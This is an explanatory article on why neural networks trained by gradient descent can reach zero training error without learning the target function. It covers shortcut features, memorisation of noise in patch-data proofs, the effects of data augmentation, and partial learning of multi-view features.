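# Feature-learning failures of gradient descent: why zero training error does not mean the target function was learned

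## How a network can fit every training example and still compute the wrong function

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To build an image classifier, engineers collect images, label each one correctly, and run an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels. They want the network to compute the target function, the rule that assigns the correct label to every possible input, including inputs nobody collected. Training error is the share of training examples that the network misclassifies, and test error is the share it misclassifies among examples not used in training.

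Large networks often reach zero training error, but this does not determine which function they compute, because training constrains a function only at the training inputs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, note that many classifiers always fit a given data set perfectly but behave differently on unseen inputs. The classifier that training produces depends largely on features, which are the directions or patterns in the input that parts of the network learn to detect.

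### The network and its training

Most of the proofs in this field concern a network with two layers. The input is a list of d numbers, written x. Each neuron in the first layer has its own list of d weights, w. It multiplies each input number by the matching weight and adds up the products, and the sum, w·x, is large when the input points in the same direction as w. The neuron then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each neuron thus responds to one direction in the input, and in that sense it detects a feature. The second layer multiplies each response by a further weight and adds the results:

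f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x) + a₂·max(0, w₂·x) + … + aₘ·max(0, wₘ·x)

With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1 and the sign of f(x) is the prediction.

The number of errors is a poor guide for adjusting weights because a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change it. Training therefore minimises a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss, which for one example is log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). This loss is 0.69 when the output is zero, 0.31 when the output has the correct sign and size 1, and about 0.00005 when it has the correct sign and size 10. If the output has the wrong sign and size 10, the loss is about 10. The training loss is the average over all training examples.

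Gradient descent starts from small random weights. At each step, it computes how the training loss would change with each weight and moves the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version used in practice, estimates this direction from a small batch of examples. Many proofs are about gradient flow, an idealisation with infinitely small steps.

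A global minimum is a setting of the weights at which the training loss is as low as it can be. With the logistic loss, once a network of the kind above classifies every training example correctly, no finite setting is the lowest, because doubling all the weights lowers the loss further. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves this for linear models, which compute just w·x. If some linear rule classifies all the training data correctly, gradient descent drives the loss towards zero while the weights grow without limit. The direction of the weights converges, and in a linear model the direction alone determines every prediction.

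### Why zero training error is easy to reach

An overparameterised network has more weights than it needs to fit its training set. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) shows that a two-layer ReLU network needs only 2n + d weights to produce any outputs, even random ones, on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, so that each becomes a single number, and places n neurons so that one switches on just before each input. The first input activates one neuron, the second activates two, and so on. The second-layer weights can then be solved for in order, with each one correcting the output at the next input without changing the outputs at earlier inputs.

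Even if a network has weights that would fit any set of labels, gradient descent may not find them. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does by replacing every label in CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a random one. A convolutional network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy with unchanged training settings and only a modestly longer run. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than chance. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but it scored 85.75% on test images. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of random labels without any retuning. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels.

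These results show that zero training error, network size and ease of training do not distinguish a network that has memorised its training labels from one that has not. They do not show that networks memorise when the labels are real.

A proof that gradient descent reaches zero training loss does not show that the network learned the target function. In *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Find Interpolating Two-layer Networks?*, Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2021) prove two theorems that concern only the training loss. The first shows that gradient descent drives the loss to zero for networks with a smoothed ReLU and fixed second-layer weights, provided the loss is already small. The second shows that, for data in four well-separated clusters and a wide enough network, one step from random weights usually makes the loss small enough for the first theorem to apply.

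Researchers still dispute why networks trained on real labels generalise as well as they do. Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training and test error by limiting how flexible the class of available functions is, but for modern networks those bounds are too loose to be informative. According to newer accounts, training tends to find the simplest of the functions that fit, for instance the one with the smallest weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to low test error, so calling a function "simple" hides a substantive assumption about the task. This assumption can fail with only two training examples.

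### A worked example with two points

Suppose the inputs are pairs of numbers and the target is the sign of the first coordinate. The training set contains two points, (1, 3) with label +1 and (−1, −3) with label −1. The model is linear, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero.

The two points are mirror images with opposite labels, so y·f(x) has the same value on both, namely w₁ + 3w₂. The training loss is therefore log(1 + e^(−(w₁ + 3w₂))), and one step of gradient descent with step size η adds this to the weights:

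η · (1, 3) / (1 + e^(w₁ + 3w₂))

The fraction changes from step to step, but the direction of the update is always (1, 3). With η = 0.2, the first step moves the weights to (0.1, 0.3) and the second to about (0.154, 0.461). After every step, the weights equal c·(1, 3), where c is positive and keeps growing.

Such a model outputs 10c on the first training point and −10c on the second. Training error is zero after one step, and the loss tends to zero. On the input (1, −3), whose correct label is +1, the output is c·(1 − 9) = −8c, which has the wrong sign and becomes more negative with further training. The model's label differs from the target's in about 40% of all directions in the plane.

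Weights of (1, 0), or any positive multiple, also fit both training points and agree with the target everywhere, and the loss tends to zero along that direction too. Gradient descent finds a different direction because the second coordinate is larger, which lets a shorter weight vector produce the same outputs. The weights (0.1, 0.3), with a length of 0.32, give an output of size 1 on both training points, while the target direction needs (1, 0), with a length of 1. The mistake therefore depends on the scale of the misleading coordinate as well as on its correlation with the label. If the training points were (1, s) and (−1, −s), the output on (1, −s) would be proportional to 1 − s², so the model would get that input right whenever s is below 1.

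A different starting point does not help in the long run. Soudry and colleagues prove that from any start the weights converge in direction to the max-margin separator, which keeps the closest training point as far as possible from the decision boundary. Here that separator is (1, 3). Suppose training starts at (5, 0), which is already the target rule. The model at first classifies (1, −3) correctly, but at step size 0.2 the prediction flips to the wrong sign after roughly 38,000 steps, by which time the loss has fallen from 0.007 to about 0.00001. Convergence in direction is generally this slow, since the distance to the limit shrinks only logarithmically with the number of steps.

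A nonlinear network can also make this error. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) study data sets like this one, in which a linear rule fits and every point appears alongside its negative, which has the opposite label. They prove that a two-layer network with leaky ReLUs (which shrink negative numbers instead of erasing them), trained by gradient flow from small initial weights, converges to the max-margin linear classifier. In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) study ordinary ReLUs on data in which same-class points are positively correlated and opposite-class points negatively correlated. They show that, from small initial weights that meet some further conditions, the neurons line up with the max-margin direction of one class or the other. On the two-point data those directions are (1, 3) and (−1,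 −3), so the network repeats the linear model's error on (1, −3).

Researchers usually cite gradient descent's preference for large margins as a reason it generalises well. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) makes that argument from standard bounds, under which predictors with a large margin have low test error. The example is consistent with those bounds because they apply to fresh data from the same source as the training set. If that source produces only (1, 3) and (−1, −3), the bounds do not cover (1, −3).

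### Three ways to fit without recovering the target

In the example, the first coordinate is a core feature, which the target depends on. The second is a spurious feature, or shortcut, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not affect the target. Relying on a shortcut is one way a network can fit the data without learning the target. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make predictions. Examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label form the majority group, and those in which it disagrees form the minority group.

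A network can also memorise noise, fitting an example through random detail found only in that example. In the random-label experiments, networks could fit the training set only this way, because there was nothing else to learn. With real labels, a network can learn the common features and memorise only the few examples that lack them.

The remaining way to learn the wrong function is to detect only some of the core features. Suppose either an animal's stripes or its outline is enough to identify it, and most training pictures show both. A network that detects only stripes relies on a valid feature but fails on a picture that shows only the outline.

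Real failures can combine these. If the worked example gains a third training point, the minority example (1, −3) with label +1, the max-margin direction becomes (1, 0) and gradient descent converges to the target. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) explains why minority examples can fail to correct the rule when there are many input coordinates. Fitting all the examples through core features takes weights whose length grows with the number of examples. A classifier can instead use the shortcut for the majority and a little extra weight to fit the few minority examples separately. That takes less total weight, so it is the max-margin solution. This classifier has zero training error on both groups but still misclassifies new minority examples.

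### Undetermined targets and missed targets

The sign of the first coordinate, the sign of the second, and the sign of their sum all classify the original two points correctly. The points therefore do not determine the target, and a learner that chose it would do so by luck or because of its built-in assumptions. Geirhos and colleagues built a similar case with images in which stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A standard network learned to classify by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. No amount of such data could have shown that shape was the intended criterion.

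*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the error outside the training range. Suppose two tax schedules agree on all incomes in that range but have different rates above it. Both produce the same training data, so any learner behaves identically on both. On at least one schedule, its expected error is therefore at least half the rate difference times the income above the point where the schedules diverge. If the rates differ by ten percentage points above $500,000, this minimum is $10,000 at an income of $700,000. In the paper's experiments, networks that learned the day of the week from dates between 1900 and 2099 had accuracies between 0.6% and 15.4% on other centuries, where guessing gives 14.3%.

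In practice, a target can be undetermined in a looser sense. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained networks for vision, medical imaging and language several times, changing arbitrary details such as the random seed. The copies had nearly equal test error but behaved differently on inputs designed to test for specific weaknesses. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the shortcut carries real extra information. For example, surgeons' ink marks around a suspicious skin lesion record a doctor's judgement that the image alone may not support, so the most accurate predictor on such data has to use them.

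A different failure occurs when gradient descent misses a target that the data distinguish from its rivals and the network can represent. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove such a case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Their label depends on whether two input signs agree, while a third sign matches the label in all but a small share of examples. The target function fits every example, but the shortcut of using the third sign fails on this minority. Over the training time that the proof covers, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority group and to 0% on the minority as the number of input coordinates grows. Training error is not exactly zero here, because SGD draws fresh examples at every step and the network keeps misclassifying the rare minority ones. The proof also requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero. With a fixed share, LaBonte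 and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network eventually also learns the target, so the failure may be temporary.

Researchers can easily conclude too soon that a network has failed to learn its target function. Bhattacharjee and colleagues first concluded that gradient descent could not find the rule for a valid Sudoku grid. They withdrew the claim after they tuned the learning rate and trained for longer, and every run reached 100% on every kind of grid tested. On another of their tasks, the check-digit rule for card numbers, the network stayed at chance after ten million examples, however they tuned the training. It never fitted its training data on that task, so this was a failure of optimisation, which is visible in the training error.

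Under some conditions, a perfect fit does imply recovery. In *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025) assume that a "teacher" model generates the labels and that the learner chooses at random among all weight settings that fit. Under these assumptions, the error on new data is exactly zero once the number of examples passes a threshold. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) found that gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows, so the choice it makes among fitting weights matters most when data are scarce. Neither result helps with the two-point example, where adding more copies of the same points would change nothing.

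### Three standards of recovery

Whether a network counts as having learned the target function depends on how strict the standard is. The weakest standard in common use is low test error on new examples from the training distribution. This test detects memorised noise, because the noise does not recur in new examples, but it can miss a shortcut almost entirely. If the shortcut fails only on a minority group that makes up 5% of the data, a network that uses only the shortcut has a test error of 5%.

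A stricter standard requires low error on each rare group, measured separately. The same network fails this standard, with 100% error on the minority. Testers must know which groups to check and have examples of them. If the training source contains no minority examples, as with the two points, they must make or collect some. D'Amour and colleagues describe two more tests of this kind. One measures performance on data that differ from the training set in a chosen way. The other alters single inputs to see whether the output changes when it should not.

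The strictest standard is that the network agrees with the target function on every input. This can sometimes be checked for tasks with an exact specification, but not for image classifiers, because nobody can write down their target function. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write the weights of 15 small networks directly from plain-language descriptions, with no training. They proved 12 of them correct on every input in a stated range, though one needed a constant corrected first. For the check-digit network, the range was all 10¹⁶ possible card numbers. Another of the 12, which computes shortest paths, had passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, but the proof showed that it gives wrong answers once a distance exceeds 4,096. When they altered single weights in such networks, tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 alterations that made a network wrong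 on at least one input.

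## Proofs on patch data: frequent features are learned and rare examples are memorised

Suppose most of the cows in a training set face right. A network could learn to detect right-facing cows and memorise the few pictures in which the cow faces left. Its training error would be zero, but it would fail on new pictures of left-facing cows. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) use this example in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* to motivate a mathematical model. They prove that gradient descent on the model's data produces the same failure, and they work out how rare a feature has to be for this to happen.

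### The data and the network

The model uses patch data, artificial inputs made of several vectors, like an image cut into squares. Each input has P patches, and each patch is a list of d numbers. There are K core features, v₁ to v_K, which are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. To generate an example, one flips a coin for the label y (+1 or −1), draws feature k with probability ρₖ, and puts y·vₖ into one of the patches. The feature therefore appears as it is in positive examples and with its sign reversed in negative ones, and the target function reads off that sign. The frequencies ρₖ add up to 1, so every example has exactly one core feature at full strength. (In the model by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li from which this one descends, most examples have more than one.)

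A second patch holds strong random noise ξ, drawn afresh for each example and unrelated to the label. The length of ξ is close to the noise strength σ_ξ. The remaining patches are background and hold faint copies of core features with the wrong sign. These copies matter only for a later comparison with linear models.

The network is convolutional, which means that it applies the same weights to every patch. It has C channels, and each channel c is a list of d weights, w_c. The output is

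F(x) = the sum of ψ(w_c·x_p) over all channels c and all patches p

The function ψ replaces the ReLU. Between −1 and 1, ψ(z) = sign(z)|z|^q/q, and outside that range it continues as a straight line with slope 1. The theorems assume q ≥ 3. With q = 3, ψ turns 0.1 into 0.0003, 1 into 0.33 and 2 into 1.33. Its slope is 0.01 at 0.1 and 1 at 1. Gradient descent changes weights in proportion to this slope, so a channel that barely responds to a pattern also barely changes in response to it.

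### Two settings of the weights that fit the same data

A single channel can fit the training set in two different ways. The first is to add up the features, w = γ·(v₁ + … + v_K), with a large γ. The feature patch of any example then gives w·(y·vₖ) = γ·y, which has the correct sign. The noise patch contributes almost nothing, because a random vector with many coordinates is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. This channel therefore also classifies new examples correctly.

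The other way is to add up the noise vectors of the n training examples, each multiplied by its label, and scale the sum by γ, which gives w = γ·(y₁ξ₁ + … + yₙξₙ). On training example i, the noise patch gives about γ·σ_ξ²·yᵢ, because the inner product of ξᵢ with itself is about σ_ξ² and its inner products with the other noise vectors are much smaller. Training error is again zero. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, each patch has ten million numbers, and σ_ξ is 5. The channel's response is then about 25γ on a training example. On a new example it is typically about 0.25γ, with a sign unrelated to the label, so the network does no better than chance.

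Bounds based on the network's flexibility cannot distinguish these two solutions. Shen and colleagues point out that considering only networks that gradient descent can reach does not help, because gradient descent could reach the noise solution if the labels were random. With true labels, the solution it reaches depends on how fast each kind of response grows from the small random initial weights.

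### How fast a response to a feature grows

Let σ₀ be the initialisation scale, the typical size of the random starting weights. It is so small that all outputs are close to zero at first. The logistic loss has a slope of ½ (ignoring the sign) at zero, so every example counts equally, and under gradient flow a channel w changes at the rate

dw/dt = (1/2n) · the sum of yᵢ·ψ′(w·x_p)·x_p over all examples i and their patches p

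where ψ′ is the slope of ψ. Now let g = w·vₖ be the channel's response to feature k. Multiplying both sides by vₖ gives the rate at which g changes. Patches with other features drop out because they are perpendicular to vₖ. An example with feature k has the patch yᵢ·vₖ, so the label enters twice and cancels, leaving ψ′(g) = g^(q−1). A share ρₖ of the examples make this contribution, so

dg/dt = ½ · ρₖ · g^(q−1)

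With q = 3, this equation makes 1/g fall at the constant rate ρₖ/2. If g starts at 0.01, then 1/g has to fall from 100 to 1 before the channel responds strongly. Halfway through that time, 1/g is about 50 and g is still only 0.02, so nearly all the growth comes at the end. For any q from 3 upwards, and leaving out constants,

time to learn feature k ≈ 1 / (σ₀^(q−2) · ρₖ)

The calculation requires at least one channel whose random initial weights point in the right direction. If the number of channels is proportional to log d, such a channel almost certainly exists for every feature.

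### How fast the network memorises an example

The same steps apply to noise. Let h = yⱼ·(w·ξⱼ) be the response to the noise in training example j, counted as positive when it supports the correct label. Only one example in n contains ξⱼ, so 1/n replaces ρₖ. On the other hand, ξⱼ has a squared length of σ_ξ², where the features have 1:

dh/dt = ½ · (σ_ξ²/n) · h^(q−1)

A longer vector also overlaps more with the random starting weights, so h starts at about σ₀·σ_ξ, and

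time to memorise an example ≈ n / (σ₀^(q−2) · σ_ξ^q)

Strong noise therefore speeds up memorisation by making both the updates and the initial response larger. Within the range the model allows, starting from smaller weights delays learning and memorisation equally, so it does not change which comes first.

Gradient descent learns feature k before it memorises if ρₖ is well above σ_ξ^q/n, and memorises first if ρₖ is well below it. Multiplying by n shows that, for the feature to be learned first, the number of training examples that contain it has to be well above σ_ξ^q.

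The order matters because, under the logistic loss, an example contributes almost nothing to the gradient once the network classifies it correctly by a comfortable margin. If the network memorises all the examples that contain feature k before learning the feature, the remaining gradient is too small to increase its response to the feature by much. The trained weights are then roughly a mixture of the two solutions above, the sum of vₖ over the frequent features plus the sum of yᵢ·ξᵢ over the examples whose feature is rare.

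This derivation ignores small overlaps between the noise vectors of different examples, and between noise and features. Shen and colleagues show that these are negligible when d is well above n² and, for learning a feature, ρₖ is also well above σ_ξ^q/√d.

### A worked example

Suppose q = 3, σ_ξ = 5 and n = 1,000, and five features occur in 50%, 44%, 2%, 2% and 2% of the examples. Both formulas contain the factor 1/σ₀, so we can leave it out when comparing them. Learning the most common feature takes 1/0.5 = 2 units of time, and learning a feature that occurs in 2% of the examples takes 1/0.02 = 50. Memorising an example takes 1,000/5³ = 8.

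After about two units, the network detects both common features and has fitted 94% of the training set. After eight units, it has memorised the other 60 examples and training error is zero. By then, its response to each rare feature has grown by only about a fifth from its tiny starting value. The cutoff for learning a feature is 125 examples, and each rare feature has only 20.

Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, can change this order. In the model, Shen and colleagues transform each example so that the features trade places, with v₁ becoming v₂, v₂ becoming v₃, and so on. Four such transformations turn the 1,000 examples into 5,000. Every feature now occurs in 20% of them and takes 1/0.2 = 5 units to learn. The transformations also shuffle the numbers in the noise patch, so the noise in an altered copy is nearly perpendicular to the original noise. The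 network would have to memorise it separately, which takes 5,000/125 = 40 units.

| | Original 1,000 examples | Augmented 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the feature in 50% of examples | 2 | 5 |
| Learning the feature in 44% of examples | 2.3 | 5 |
| Learning a feature in 2% of examples | 50 | 5 |
| Memorising one example | 8 | 40 |

These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors, so they can compare times that are far apart, such as 8 and 50, but can't predict numbers of training steps or what happens close to the cutoff. If the features were balanced within a set of only 1,000 examples, the comparison would be 5 against 8, which is too close to tell which comes first. Much of the benefit here comes from having more examples, which gives each one a smaller share of the average loss. Weaker noise would also be enough. With σ_ξ = 2, memorisation takes 125 units on the original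 data, so the network learns all five features first.

### The two theorems

The theorems make this argument rigorous for gradient descent with small steps. They assume that one feature has a fixed share of the data and that every other feature occurs in far fewer than σ_ξ^q examples. For training without augmentation, Shen and colleagues prove that the network, with high probability, reaches a moment at which it classifies every training example correctly with a clear margin. Up to and including that moment, its test error satisfies

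test error ≥ (½ − O(1/√C)) · (ρ₂ + ρ₃ + … + ρ_K)

Apart from the O(1/√C) term, which shrinks as the number of channels grows, the bound is half the total frequency of the rare features. The factor of one half arises because the network has no useful response to a rare feature, so its output on such an example depends on how it happens to respond to unfamiliar noise. With the paper's sample parameters, rare features appear in half the data, so a network with perfect training accuracy still has a test error of at least about 25%.

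With the frequencies from the worked example, the bound would be only about 3%, even though the network does no better than chance on three of the five kinds of example.

The theorem on augmented data uses the same assumptions. The network fits all the original and altered examples after a number of steps proportional to K/σ₀^(q−2). Its test error is then close to zero, and is smaller for larger d. Because the network has learned all K features, it would also remain accurate if their proportions changed.

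### Whether longer training repairs the failure

Both theorems describe the network when it first fits all the training data. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the network could still learn the rare features later, though they expect the gradients to stay small.

Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, close much of this gap in a similar model. Their data have common, rare and extremely rare features, one patch of strong noise, and weaker background noise. They prove that plain training reaches perfect training accuracy and then stays at chance on all examples without a common feature for many further steps, up to a high power of d. The theorem does not cover unlimited training, so it does not prove that the failure is permanent. The network in this proof has only one neuron for each class.

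### A linear model would learn the rare features

The nonlinear ψ partly causes the failure. For the same data without background patches, Shen and colleagues also calculate the max-margin linear classifier, which gradient descent on a linear model converges to. Its weight on feature k is close to 1/(1 + σ_ξ²/nₖ), where nₖ is the number of examples with that feature. With σ_ξ = 5, a feature in 500 examples gets a weight of 0.95 and a feature in 20 examples gets 0.44. The linear classifier stores some noise, but in high dimension it still recognises the rare feature in new examples.

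That advantage disappears once the background patches are included. Suppose a classifier responds to every feature with strength 1, and an input has 1,000 background patches, each holding a feature at strength 0.002 with the wrong sign. A linear model adds these up to −2, which outweighs the +1 from the true feature. With q = 3, ψ shrinks each wrong contribution to about three billionths, so their total is far smaller than the true feature's contribution. Shen and colleagues show that no linear model has low test error on such data. However, ψ also makes the network more likely to memorise strong noise before it has learned a rare feature.

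### Augmentation when features cannot trade places

The augmentation in the theorem turns common features into rare ones. A horizontal flip does this for the direction a cow faces, but Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) note in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* that no flip or crop turns a brown cow into a black one. They study Mixup, which trains the network on weighted averages of two inputs and of their labels.

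In Zou and colleagues' model, the rare features occur in about n^(1/4) of the n training examples, or roughly six when n is 1,000. Plain training memorises the noise in those examples, and its test error is proportional to how often the rare features occur. Mixup, which trains on averaged inputs, brings test error close to zero without any assumption about how the features are related. A rare feature often appears together with a common one in an averaged input. The network's response to the common feature grows rapidly, which speeds up the growth of its response to the rare one. Most of this benefit arises early in training. When Zou and colleagues switched Mixup off partway through training in experiments, test error was about as low as with Mixup throughout, or lower.

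Oh and Yun analyse two methods that work on patches. Cutout blanks out random parts of each training image. In their model, some altered copies lose the patch with strong noise but keep the feature, and the network learns rare features from those copies. It still fails to learn extremely rare ones, because there are too many background patches for Cutout to remove all the weaker noise.

CutMix pastes random patches from one image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the number of patches. Oh and Yun prove that a network trained with CutMix learns even the extremely rare features. When the CutMix loss is at its minimum, all patches from training examples with the same label contribute equally to the output, whether they hold a common feature, a rare feature or noise. The network therefore also memorises noise, which Oh and Yun warn could hurt accuracy on real images.

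They also ran a simulation with 300 examples and feature frequencies of 80%, 15% and 5%. Plain training learned only the common features, Cutout also learned the rare ones, and CutMix learned all of them about equally. The parameters did not meet the theorems' conditions, which suggests that the differences between the methods do not depend on those exact conditions.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Oh and Yun trained a ResNet-18 (a widely used convolutional network with 18 layers) on CIFAR10 and got a test accuracy of 95.16% with ordinary crops and flips, 96.05% with Cutout added, and 96.29% with CutMix added instead. To check whether the gain came from unusual images, they retrained the networks on a tenth of the data and looked up a published regularity score, which is low for images that are hard to classify, for each image that a network got wrong. The average score of the misclassified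 images was 0.687 for plain training, 0.679 for Cutout and 0.670 for CutMix. The order agrees with the theory, but the differences are small, and the score measures the rarity of a feature only indirectly.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, either of two features is enough to identify a class. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for this data, removing part of the features at random during training makes the network learn both features.

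### Experiments with images and with unbalanced positions

Shen and colleagues tested their account of augmentation on the cat and dog images in CIFAR10. They generated one row of random pixels and added it to some of the training images, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs, so the row's position was a clue to the label. The test images did not contain the row.

They compared three ways of training a ResNet-20. The baseline always used the centre of the image. The second version cropped the image at random, which moved everything by a few pixels. The third moved only the added row, by up to two pixels in either direction. The third version is the most informative because it gives the network no additional information about cats or dogs.

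Moving only the row improved test accuracy. This is expected when the rows start at adjacent heights, 15 and 16, because the shifted positions overlap and most of the clue is lost. But accuracy also improved with the rows at heights 12 and 19, or 9 and 22, where even after a two-pixel shift the position of a row perfectly predicts whether the image shows a cat or a dog. The shift must therefore have made the clue harder to learn. Random cropping sometimes improved accuracy more, perhaps because it also varies the position of useful features.

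The added row was the same in every image that had one, so it was a spurious feature, not noise specific to one example. The experiment supports the general idea that augmentation changes how easily a network learns different patterns, but it does not test the formula for memorisation times.

Another experiment comes closer to the theorem. Each input was a strip of 15 pixels, with the core feature in one pixel and noise in the others. Shen and colleagues first built a balanced training set, in which the feature appeared about equally often at each position, and then added many more examples, all with the feature at the third pixel. A small convolutional network reached at least 99% training accuracy on every training set, but the extra examples did not improve accuracy on a balanced test set unless the noise was very strong, and in some cases they lowered it. With very strong noise, the balanced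 set was too small for the network to learn the feature at any position, whereas with the larger set it at least learned the feature at the third pixel.

Additional examples can fail to help even when their labels are all correct. This is especially surprising in a convolutional network, which many people expect to recognise a pattern wherever it appears. According to the growth equations, extra examples of the common kind lengthen the time to learn a rare feature and the time to memorise an example by the same factor, so they do not change which happens first. This explains why accuracy does not improve, but not why it drops.

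Shen and colleagues also tested how well altered copies can replace new images. They kept the CIFAR10 training set at 50,000 images but replaced some of them with fixed, altered copies of the others. As long as at least half the images were independent, accuracy was nearly as high as with 50,000 independent ones. In those cases each image had at most one altered copy, which is hardly enough to teach a network that position is irrelevant in general. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that augmentation works by making useful features easier to learn.

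### Detectors follow the frequencies of patterns

The failure described so far depends on noise that is strong and different in every example. Brutzkus and Globerson (2020), in *An Optimization and Generalization Analysis for Max-Pooling Networks*, study patch data without such noise. Every patch holds one of a fixed set of perpendicular patterns. One pattern occurs once in every positive example and never in a negative one, another does the reverse, and the rest are distractors that occur at random in both classes. The network uses max-pooling, so each channel passes on only its largest response across the patches.

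At each step, gradient descent moves a channel that counts in favour of the positive class towards the pattern it responds to most in each positive example, and away from the pattern it responds to most in each negative example. The positive pattern occurs only in positive examples, so the channel never moves away from it. Distractors are equally common in both classes and have no such advantage. Brutzkus and Globerson prove that if such a channel responds most to the positive pattern at the start, this response grows by at least a ninth of the step size at every step, while its response to every other pattern never exceeds the channel's initial length. What a channel learns therefore depends on how much more often a pattern occurs in one class than in the other. Shen and colleagues derive the same dependence for a spurious feature that recurs across their patch data.

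Brutzkus and Globerson show that this network can fit any labels on a set of inputs whose size grows exponentially with d, so some other training method could reach zero training error and still have a very high test error. Gradient descent instead drives the training loss to zero with a test error of order √(d/m), where m is the number of training examples. The proof requires more than 8d³ channels and assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other, on separate halves of the data. In experiments with ordinary training and 500 channels, the network also did well when random noise was added to every pattern.

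The two results are compatible. In Brutzkus and Globerson's data, each class has a single pattern that occurs in all its examples, and the norm of the added noise is no larger than that of the patterns. Going by the comparison of learning and memorising times, the network should learn such a frequent feature well before it memorises examples, although that comparison comes from a different network.

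### How much depends on the assumptions

The proofs by Shen and colleagues require the patch length d to be well above n², where n is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, that means more than a million numbers per patch, whereas an entire CIFAR10 image has 3,072. Their sample parameters set n to d^0.33 and the number of patches to d, which for 1,000 examples gives about 1.2 billion patches of 1.2 billion numbers each. Oh and Yun's simulation suggests that the effect does not need such sizes, since it appeared with patches of 2,000 numbers.

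The number of channels is a more serious restriction. It grows only like log d, so the channel with the strongest response dominates the output and the proof can follow that channel alone. Real networks are much wider, and Shen and colleagues write that extending the analysis to them would require tracking every channel. The theorems also fix the second-layer weights and use the whole training set at each step, whereas practitioners train all layers with SGD.

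This model also assumes that the noise is independent of the label, so memorising it cannot help the network classify new examples. But real images of a rare kind may share details that look like noise in a small sample. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) replaces the independent noise with noise whose distribution depends on the class. A network that memorises such noise also learns some information about the class, which helps it classify new examples of rare kinds.

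*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for linear models. These models can recover certain features that occur only once in the training data, and can then classify inputs that combine several of them in new ways. In an experiment, the training data included handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection, with one image of each. Networks with a suitable structure correctly classified test inputs containing two of these characters, provided they had memorised the training examples.

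## Proofs and tests on data with several sufficient features: one network learns only some of them

A network can miss a feature even when the feature is common. If most pictures of cars show both wheels and headlights, a network that detects wheels classifies most of them correctly, and the remaining gradient does little to make it detect headlights. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proves that this happens on a form of patch data.

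They wanted to explain why an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, can be more accurate than its members even when those differ only in their random seed. They trained ten such ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR100 (small images in 100 classes). Every network fitted the training set almost perfectly, and all ten had nearly the same test accuracy, but averaging their outputs raised test accuracy by about five percentage points. The networks must therefore make partly different mistakes.

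### Data with two sufficient features per class

The simplest version of the model has two classes and four features. Features v₁ and v₂ each identify class 1, and v₃ and v₄ each identify class 2. In class 1, 80% of examples contain both v₁ and v₂ at full strength, 10% contain only v₁, and 10% contain only v₂. Each class 1 example also contains v₃ or v₄ at a strength of 0.1, just as a car's headlight can look a little like a cat's eye. Class 2 is built the same way with the two pairs of features swapped. Allen-Zhu and Li call examples with both of their class's features multi-view and those with only one single-view.

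The network is convolutional, with two layers and a separate group of neurons for each class. Its activation function is a smoothed ReLU, so a neuron's response g to a feature grows slowly at first and then very fast, as in the earlier patch-data proofs. Allen-Zhu and Li use the exponent q = 4, so the growth rate is proportional to g³ and 1/g² falls at a constant rate.

This turns a small initial advantage into a large one. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are equally common and equally strong, and the neurons that respond most to them start at 0.011 and 0.010. By the time the response to v₁ reaches 1, its value of 1/g² has fallen by about 8,263. The value for v₂ has fallen by the same amount, from 10,000 to 1,737, so the response to v₂ is only 0.024, and the ratio between the two responses has grown from 1.1 to about 40.

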